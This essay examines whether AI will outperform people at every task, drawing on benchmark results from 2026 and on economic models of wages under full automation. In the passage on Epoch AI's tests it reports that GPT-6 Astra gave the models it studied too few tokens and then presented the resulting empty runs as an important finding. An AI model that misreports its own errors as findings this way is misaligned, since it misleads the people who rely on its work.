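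The reply is strong, because the generality of a Turing machine requires very little. A 1980s pocket computer with unlimited memory would also have it, but it would not be intelligent. Still, people learn medicine, plumbing and algebra with the same brain, although evolution prepared them for none of these. Goldfeder and colleagues call this adaptation rather than generality, so the dispute is partly about words.

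Both sides accept that machines can surpass people. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, an AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. If they are right about specialisation, machines might together outperform people at everything, even if no single machine did.

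The case for specialists also compares machines with other machines, not with people. A general system could be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein structures and still be much better than any biologist. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a single system could match a specialist if it contained specialised parts. Some large models already work this way, sending each input to only some of their parameters.

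### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the No Free Lunch theorem, which they take to mean that no single learning method is best for every problem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give exact versions of the theorem. The best-known concerns problems in which a learner has to label each input 0 or 1. Let X be a finite set of inputs. Each problem f is one way of labelling all of them, so there are 2^|X| problems. The learner sees the labels of some inputs and predicts the rest. For every learner,

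(1 / 2^|X|) Σ accuracy on unseen inputs in problem f = 1/2

where the sum covers every problem f. Averaged over all problems with equal weight, every learner does exactly as well as guessing.

Suppose, for example, that the inputs are four mornings, and the label is 1 if the sun rises and 0 if it doesn't. There are 16 possible problems, one for each way of labeling the mornings. A learner sees that the sun rose on the first three mornings and must predict the fourth. Only two problems fit what it has seen, one in which the sun rises again and one in which it doesn't. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right in one and wrong in the other. The same is true for any other pattern on the first three mornings, so its average accuracy across all 16 problems is 50%.

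The theorem therefore gives no advantage to specialists. If every problem counted equally, a protein specialist, a general system and a person would all tie. A related version supports the weaker claim that for every learner, there is some task at which it probably does badly and another learner does perfectly. But that may be a task nobody cares about.

The result is so discouraging because of the equal weights. Almost all possible sets of labels have no pattern, so they can't be compressed. For a random string of n bits, the chance that a program at least k bits shorter can produce it is at most 2^(1−k), or about one in 500,000 for k = 20. Learning from examples can't work on patternless data, because the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the others.

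Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and the labels compressed far too well to be random. They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them into images, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned from them even though the tables had no visual structure. Language models also assign higher probability to simpler sequences, even before training. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single flexible learner with a bias toward simplicity can do well on a wide range of real problems.

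This finding also gives some support to Legg and Hutter's decision to weight simple environments more heavily, but it doesn't justify their exact weights. The argument from limited computing power is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the theorem.

### A general factor in AI scores

Another way to study generality is to see whether models that do well on one test also do well on others, as people tend to on mental tests. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this pattern in people to a single factor, g, which typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences between their scores.

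Krakauer applied the same method to AI models released between 2019 and 2025. On five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, one factor accounted for 90% of the differences between 19 models. Much of this was because newer models score higher on all the tests, and removing the effect of release date lowered the figure to 77%. The share explained by one factor also fell over time, from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those from the following six months. Krakauer attributes this fall to specialisation, as developers added reasoning, tools and training for programming. Krakauer argues that AI is becoming more varied instead of converging on one general ability.

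The evidence for this is thin. Each of the two periods includes only seven models, and Krakauer did not find a statistically significant second factor. After removing the general factor, Krakauer finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24, and interprets this as a trade-off between skills. But the general factor depends almost equally on all five tests, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, this alone makes their average correlation about −0.25.

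A general factor also does not show how machines compare with people. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 on one test and 70, 80 and 90 on another. A single factor explains all the differences between the models, but a person who scores 50 on both tests scores higher than every model on the first and lower than every model on the second.

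## Test results across kinds of task

Machines could overtake people at one kind of task after another, perhaps over decades, or at nearly everything at about the same time. Test results from late 2026 show which pattern AI has followed so far, but each test compares machines with people differently, so the scores cannot be put on a single scale.

### Mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof consisting of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After such a check, people mainly have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized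 Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes his own computer checks, which also confirmed a 76,000-line version and a proof of the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore joint work with a mathematician, and doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. Other results needed less human expertise. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents have solved several important open problems, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and that some of the people who prompted such agents had no formal mathematical expertise.

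Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000. Whether AI could ever solve one was still debated in *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an earlier Epoch AI interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs of general statements, made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

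An open problem sets a very high human standard, because everyone who has tried it has failed. The comparison is still a little unfair to people, because they solved the problems they found easy long ago, and the machines started with everything that earlier mathematicians had worked out. A count of solved problems also leaves out how many attempts failed.

### Theoretical physics

Chandra and colleagues tested AI on 50 unpublished calculations from current physics research. They asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of and kept even those that AI could solve. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field much longer.

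One problem concerns the Page time of a black hole, a turning point in how it releases information. A published paper calculates this time in five dimensions, and the solver must rework the calculation for four. The new equations have no exact solution, so the solver has to write a program that handles them carefully near the points where they break down. Someone who co-wrote the paper needed about a day to solve the problem.

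GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the two open-weight models tested solved 27 and 21. GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 without web search, so it had apparently memorised much of the research literature. The one problem it failed with web search, which no model solved, was to find an equation that produces a given curve. Several of its other answers looked wrong until the specialists found errors in their own solutions.

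Nobody gave the whole set to a person, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of it. The human comparison is therefore an estimate of how long each specialist would need. Each agent attempted the set only once. If the 50 problems were a random sample of such calculations, a score of 49 would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 89%.

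In research, a calculation with a definite answer comes after somebody has found a question worth asking and put it in a form that can be answered. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are not good at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier and equally interesting one. When asked for new problems, agents concentrate on details that a physicist might find dull. Chandra and colleagues note that these are impressions rather than measurements.

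In October they also wrote that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, but this soon went out of date. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof by OpenAI's AI about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the field. But people had already posed the Yang–Mills problem, so the proof doesn't settle whether agents can choose good problems themselves.

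### Questions that people find easy

The same generation of models makes mistakes on questions that need no expertise. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

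The questions come in groups of four, which vary the details but need the same skill. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model is right on a single try, and how often it gets all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 answers in a row. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries, but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. The results for five of the 18 models, including three of the top five, were:

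| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right | All 16 right: mathematics and symbols | All 16 right: vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |

A model that was right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 answers right only 72% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions, which it tends to get wrong every time.

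Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, since nearly every group contained at least one question that the model could answer. This seems too generous for GPT-6.2 Astra. Four tries at each question raised its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so it probably could not answer most of the questions it missed, even when it could answer similar ones.

Misjudged images account for 73% of all wrong answers. Models most often mistake a position, direction or path, or miscount objects, often by one. More time to reason barely helps on vision tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score for getting all 16 answers right rose only from 67% to 70% on vision, compared with 55% to 98% on mathematics and symbols.

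People also get some of these questions wrong. Four people tried one question from each group with pen and paper, and Kelly and colleagues kept the group only if at least three of them answered correctly. On the questions they kept, individual people were right 91% of the time. When the researchers asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty. The best models therefore beat a typical person on single tries, although the test was limited to questions that people did well on and that some earlier model had got wrong. Nobody measured whether people would get 16 answers in a row right. If their errors were independent, a 91% success rate would give them about a 22% chance of doing so.

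People and models differ most clearly in which kinds of task they do best on. On the full set of candidate questions, people scored highest on vision, at 84%, and lowest on mathematics and symbols, at 76%. The models showed the reverse order on the final set, averaging 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and symbols. Because the two sets of questions differ, only the order of the scores can be compared.

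*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in the models it tested. Its 2,876 visual questions are ones that people find easy, and it aimed to establish this independently of how models perform. This makes it less likely that the weakness described above simply reflects the decision to keep questions that models had failed.

### Paid work

OpenAI's GDPval gives models assignments from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Experienced professionals then compare the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74.1% of comparisons, according to Towards AI's *TAI #183*.

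The success rate is much lower on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. A system succeeds only if a client would accept its work. Import AI (2026) reports that the best model in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, succeeded at 16.1% of the projects. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) describes another test from that month, by the University of California, Berkeley, in which agents completed about one in four tasks.

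The tests differ in the material they provide and the work they require. A GDPval assignment comes with full instructions and the necessary files, and usually requires a document. A freelance project may require a film or a 3D model, whose parts have to work together. An AI model can therefore write a better report than most consultants but be unable to finish an animation that anyone would pay for.

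Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on Epoch AI's own research and design work and graded them by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had seen many examples of Epoch AI's style but still designed a chart too cluttered to read easily.

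A model can score 65% on a test and still need people for most of the work. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, the model meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95%, it meets them all about 60% of the time, and at 99%, about 90%. Automation could therefore look far away for years and then arrive quickly. Epoch AI has already handed one task, making basic charts, over to AI and removed it from the test.

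The newest models have not reached this standard on the remaining tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two in the title, and none did work that would be acceptable from an employee.

### Physical work

Outperforming people at everything would include nursing, plumbing and cooking, but most tests of AI involve only a computer. Robots have to cope with unfamiliar rooms and objects. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its robot model π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The two-armed, wheeled robot could put dishes in a sink or tidy a bedroom, but it often made mistakes.

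This test shows that a robot can use a household skill in an unfamiliar house, which older industrial robots could not do. Nobody gave a person the same chores under the same conditions, so the test does not measure how robots compare with people. Most adults would presumably have finished the chores quickly and almost without error. The test is also too old to indicate how good the best robots are now.

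### What the tests miss

In mathematics, unlike most work, one success is enough. If a program such as Lean can check the proofs, a system that finds a correct one on only 5% of independent attempts will almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts, and the failed attempts do no harm. A nurse who gives the right dose on only one attempt in 20 is no use. This may partly explain why a model can produce a historic proof yet be unreliable at ordinary work, where nobody can easily check every result.

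Many jobs also require noticing questions that nobody has asked. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An agent correctly answered that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but did not mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale was delayed past August 2027. The agent would get full marks on a test that graded only the answer to her question.

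Other tasks have no correct answer to check against. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, found no major errors in the result and thought it would have taken people months. But the first version was joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but did not find any of them itself. Mollick admits the instructions may have partly caused the problems.

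Mollick also asked Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of attention a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter on planned public works for equipment sellers. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick thought the plan was as good as one from a team of business students, but he stopped before the launch, partly because he worried that Fable would take customers' money and give them a poor product. The trial therefore didn't test whether Fable could run a business for a year. METR's time horizons have a similar limit, since most of the tasks used to measure them end in a result that a program can check.

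Most of these tests compare a machine with one person, or with one person's piece of work, so they provide little evidence about whether a machine meets the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, which is to beat large groups of experts. The main exception is the famous mathematical problems, which the whole profession had failed to solve. But a group of Fields medallists objected in September 2026 that solving a problem is not the same as advancing mathematical understanding.

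### Some tasks first

Several gaps have closed or narrowed within a year:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval: wins or ties against a professional | 38.8% (GPT-5) | 74.1% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Remote Labor Index: acceptable projects | 2.5% (October 2025) | 16.1% (July 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0: tasks using ordinary software | 65.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game | The best models struggled to win | Over 90% of games won, six months later |

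The OSWorld figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which also reports that the newer model needed about 40 minutes a task, down from 75. Stewart describes the progress at *Slay the Spire*, and the figure for that game is for its lowest difficulty. Visual perception is also improving quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16 points higher on the visual part of Humanity's First Exam than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September.

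The gaps that have lasted longest are in judgment, taste and recognising one's own mistakes. They have lasted partly because of how researchers choose tests. Once models do well on a test, researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart, so they write a harder one. Kelly and colleagues discarded questions that no model failed, and Epoch AI dropped the charts that Fable could make. Current tests will therefore always show some weaknesses, even if the particular weaknesses change. But Epoch AI's standard is the quality of work it expects from its own staff. This standard does not rise when models improve, so their failure to reach it is better evidence of a lasting gap.

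The results fit the view that machines become superhuman at some tasks before others. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that the best models fell short of an ordinary employee's standard at Epoch AI. Performance varies even among the tasks models are good at. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 at programming (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared models on 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6 Astra's successor came first overall, but it too was weak at software engineering.

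One model can now do many of these tasks, which the chess computers could not. Deep Blue's victory did not improve machine translation, but a better general model can improve at physics, office work and counting mugs at once. Machines might therefore pass people at the remaining computer tasks in much less time than the decades between chess and the Riemann hypothesis. Physical work could take longer, because a robot also needs reliable hands and practice in real buildings.

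## Economic evidence on human activity after machines excel

Even if machines could do every task better than people, people might still do much of the world's work. A machine that is busy with one task can't do another, so it could make sense to leave some tasks to people even though machines would do them better. Customers may also want a person for some activities, and the law may require one. No economy has such machines yet, so most of the evidence about wages comes from models.

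### Comparative advantage

A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other work to do it, even when somebody else is better at the task in absolute terms. Suppose that an AI with a robot can produce 100 market analyses or cook 50 meals in an hour, while a person can produce one analysis or cook five meals:

| | Analyses an hour | Meals an hour | Analyses given up for each meal |
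|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The AI is better at both cooking and analysis, but in the time it takes to cook a meal, it could produce two analyses, while the person could produce only a fifth of one in the time they take to cook a meal. If the person cooks for an hour, the AI saves six minutes of cooking and can use them to produce ten more analyses, so the person should cook.

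The cook's pay could still be very low. If anybody can rent the AI for $1 an hour, a meal from the AI costs 2 cents. Nobody will pay the cook more than that for the same meal, so a cook who makes five meals an hour earns at most 10 cents an hour.

Now suppose AI hours are scarce and each analysis sells for $10. An hour of the AI's time can then earn $1,000, so using it to cook 50 meals costs $20 a meal in lost income. The person can charge up to $20 a meal, and so earn up to $100 an hour, if customers will pay that much for dinner.

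At either price, an hour of the person's work is worth at most a tenth as much as an hour of the AI's, because the person cooks a tenth as many meals in that time. Comparative advantage determines who cooks, but whether the cook can live on the wages depends on how scarce machine time is.

### Scarce machines or scarce land

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) gives the optimistic reading in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Human brains don't run on computer chips, so a shortage of chips limits AI without limiting people. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor can provide one worth only $200. If the same computing power could earn $2,000 in electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would earn $1,000 less, so the human doctor should see the patient. Smith adds that a society made rich by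 AI could pay its doctors and hairdressers very well.

Smith discusses the obvious counterexample, horses. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once people had motor vehicles, the city land and human care that horses needed became more valuable for other uses. People also need land and energy, which data centres could use instead. When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that good jobs were possible, and he recommended laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. Another reply, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objects that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world so unlike the present one.

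Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the pessimistic case with a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital, such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is aALᵃ⁻¹Kᵇ. If AI can replace workers completely, running more of it has the same effect as adding workers.

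For example, suppose the exponents are a = 0.6 for labour and b = 0.4 for capital. If AI multiplies the labour supply by 100 while capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls to 16% of its old level. If capital also grows 100 times, the wage returns to its old level. Now suppose production also depends on land, which is fixed in supply, and the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. Multiplying both labour and capital by 100 then cuts the wage to 63% of its old level, and technology would have to become about 58% more productive to make up for this.

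Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough to raise wages for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year, after 30,000 years it would have multiplied by about 10¹²⁹, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the scarcity of land and energy would push wages down.

In an economy without AI, wages cannot stay below what people need to survive, because the workforce would shrink until wages rose again. Machines that could do all the same work as people would remove this floor, since wages could fall to the cost of running a machine. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. People could still survive on dividends, government benefits or charity.

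Smith and Barnett both accept the principle of comparative advantage but disagree about which resource will run short. A shortage of something that only machines need, such as chips, protects wages by raising the price of machine time, but a shortage of something that people also need, such as land, doesn't protect wages.

### Models of full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the path to full automation. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the tasks that need the least first. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one is of little use without the others.

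At first, automation raises wages, because the tasks that only people can do hold back everything else. But as machines take over more tasks, all the workers have to compete for the few that remain. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do. Labour earns more than capital only while

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%. Only people can do the other 9%, but there are more than enough workers to do those tasks.

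When capital can grow too, the result depends on whether it grows fast enough to keep up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
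| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, but never all | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, wages collapse even though output eventually grows 18% a year. Adding a resource in fixed supply hurts workers further, as Barnett argues, and wages then peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Automating research helps workers, because better technology raises the value of all work. Korinek and Suh do not combine these two effects in one model, so they leave open which would be stronger.

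They also assume that a unit of capital and a unit of labour are equally good at every automated task. So nobody in the model can be relatively better at cooking than at analysis, which rules out the kind of specialisation in the cooking example.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, drops this assumption and lets the computing power needed to replace a person vary from task to task. He assumes that AI can do all work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. In his model, bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, does not.

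In this model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. People cannot simply specialise in part of it, because there are only so many of them and the economy would stop growing when that part ran short. If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s) H(s))

Q is the total supply of computing power, H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and CEU(s) is the computing power it would take to replace one of them. A is the output per unit of computing power. The wage for skill s is A × CEU(s), the value of the computing power that a worker saves. In the cooking example, the wage is a tenth of the price of an AI hour.

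Restrepo's result contradicts Smith's claim that the value of AI's time will keep rising without limit as AI makes society richer. In Restrepo's model, that value settles at a constant, so wages stop growing while output continues to grow with computing power, and workers' share of income approaches zero. By the estimates Restrepo cites, a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains perform up to about 10²⁸, while computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴.

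Total wages would still be higher than before AGI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produce now, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much. The argument covers total wages, not each person's, and it assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land is also scarce, the workers in the zone would have to compete with machines for it. Restrepo replies that the combined income from work and land would still rise, but this wouldn't help a worker who owns no land.

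People might keep some of the supplementary work, though Restrepo calls this only an "intriguing possibility". Fortune (2026) reported it more strongly, as an argument that most human work will never be automated because it isn't important enough. Pay for this work also wouldn't keep rising, because machines would take it over if wages rose above the cost of the computing power.

### Bottlenecks before full automation

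These results describe an economy in which machines can do everything. Until then, the tasks they can't do may hold back the rest, as human approval does under Amdahl's law. Suppose that a product needs ten equally important tasks and output is

Y = 1 / (0.1/y₁ + 0.1/y₂ + … + 0.1/y₁₀)

where y₁ to y₁₀ are the amounts of each task. If every amount is 1, output is 1. If machines increase nine of the amounts without limit and the tenth stays at 1, output rises only to 10.

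Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a formula of this kind to study American growth. They estimate that if people had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between then and 2023, even if machines had still improved as much as they did. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth in their model reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060.

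Jones and Tonetti's paper is preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones also concludes that growth will speed up only once machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough.

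Bottlenecks can benefit the people who work in them. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) considers products whose quality depends on every task, so that one bad part can ruin the whole. Suppose a worker splits the day equally between two tasks and does each with a quality of 0.5. Multiplying these gives a product quality of 0.25. If a machine does one task with a quality of 0.8, the worker can spend all day on the other and do it with a quality of 1, which raises the product's quality to 0.8. The worker's remaining task is now more valuable, so pay can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

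People can also lose tasks at which they have a comparative advantage. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a series of steps and shows that this can happen when AI does several in a row. For example, a person might be the better choice for the middle step of a report, but the company will let the AI do every step if passing the report to the person and back costs more than the person's contribution is worth.

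### Activities that need a person

People value some activities partly because a person does them. A robot that ran 100 metres in five seconds would not replace Olympic sprinters, just as motorcycles have not, because spectators want to see how fast a person can run. The robot would still be the better runner, so the example does not contradict the claim that machines will outperform people at everything.

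*If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* notes that listeners may want to know that a song was sung by a human. That preference would protect human musicians' work in concerts more than in background music for advertisements, where few listeners care who made it.

Restrepo doubts that a preference for human care would last. He imagines an AI that performs as well as the best therapists, is available at any hour and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. His argument is convincing for diagnosis, where patients want the right answer, but less so for companionship. A friend's visit matters partly because the friend chose to come and could have been somewhere else.

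Law and public office need someone who can answer for decisions. Voters can remove a minister, and a court can hold a company's directors liable. Korinek and Suh call the work of priests, judges and lawmakers "nostalgic jobs", which society may reserve for people even when machines could do them as well or better. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing after full automation became technically possible. But they note that human judges might be hard to defend if machines were clearly fairer and made fewer errors.

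Leaders of AI companies disagree publicly about how much control people should give AI. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that people will want to hand over "life-critical" decisions to AI, but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if AI would decide better. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both argued against giving up human control.

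Accountability might not keep many people busy. If one official had to sign 1,000 AI-written decisions in an eight-hour day, they would have less than half a minute for each. The official would be answerable for decisions they hadn't really made. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the cost of human checking as the main limit on growth. In its model, companies that run more AI agents than people can check produce work that looks useful but damages the economy. Checking could therefore employ many people, if they can judge the machines' work.

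### Chess and mathematics

Chess engines have been better than every person for about two decades, and people still play chess for pleasure. Chess has remained a contest between people partly because tournaments forbid players from consulting an engine during a game. Correspondence chess, which allows engines, has changed much more. Very few players have ever earned a living from chess, so it is better evidence that people will stay active than that they will stay employed.

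Mathematics is harder to protect in this way because other people need its results. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, called for action on the problems AI is causing in mathematical research. Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, welcomed the declaration and said the goal of mathematical research is human understanding, according to the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*.

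On September 11, 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

If the goal of mathematics is human understanding, a machine cannot achieve it for people, although it could help by explaining its proofs. Mathematicians would then have a reason to continue however good machines became. But engineers and governments also pay for mathematics to use its results, and a correct proof that nobody understands may be good enough for them. Mathematics could therefore lose some of its funding even if people continue to do it.

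### Employment in 2026

AI has not yet caused widespread unemployment, but it may be affecting young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no clear fall in the total number of employees.

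By contrast, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Young people were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general slowdown. A slowdown can hit young people hardest because employers often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. The three findings could all be right, since they come from different countries and measure different things.

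Workers' share of income is closer to what Restrepo's model describes. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026). The share for the whole year is on course to be the lowest since records began in 1929. But it was already falling long before language models existed, so AI can't be the only cause.

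None of these figures shows what would happen if machines were better than people at everything, because machines are not. The task scores showed that the best models still fall short of an ordinary employee's standard in some office work. Companies have also been slow to adopt existing models. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

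Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect such delays to matter more than the machines' abilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system, for example, still has to retrain staff, change its records and settle who is liable for mistakes. The paper also describes a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

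The low rate of adoption supports their view of the present, but it does not determine the long-run outcome. Restrepo's long-run results would be the same if institutions took 40 years to adapt instead of five, although people would have far more time to prepare.

### Competition

People might lose work even when both they and their employers would prefer that they keep it. A law firm that prefers human researchers may have to replace them if its rivals offer the same advice at a tenth of the price. Genewein and colleagues expect the pressure to automate to be greatest on the last tasks that need people, because those tasks would slow down all the others.

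Workers' enjoyment of a task may even give employers a reason to automate it. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, points out that hourly pay doesn't stop people from spending more time on pleasant tasks than their employer wants. A laboratory whose scientists spend too much time designing experiments and too little writing them up could have a machine design the experiments.

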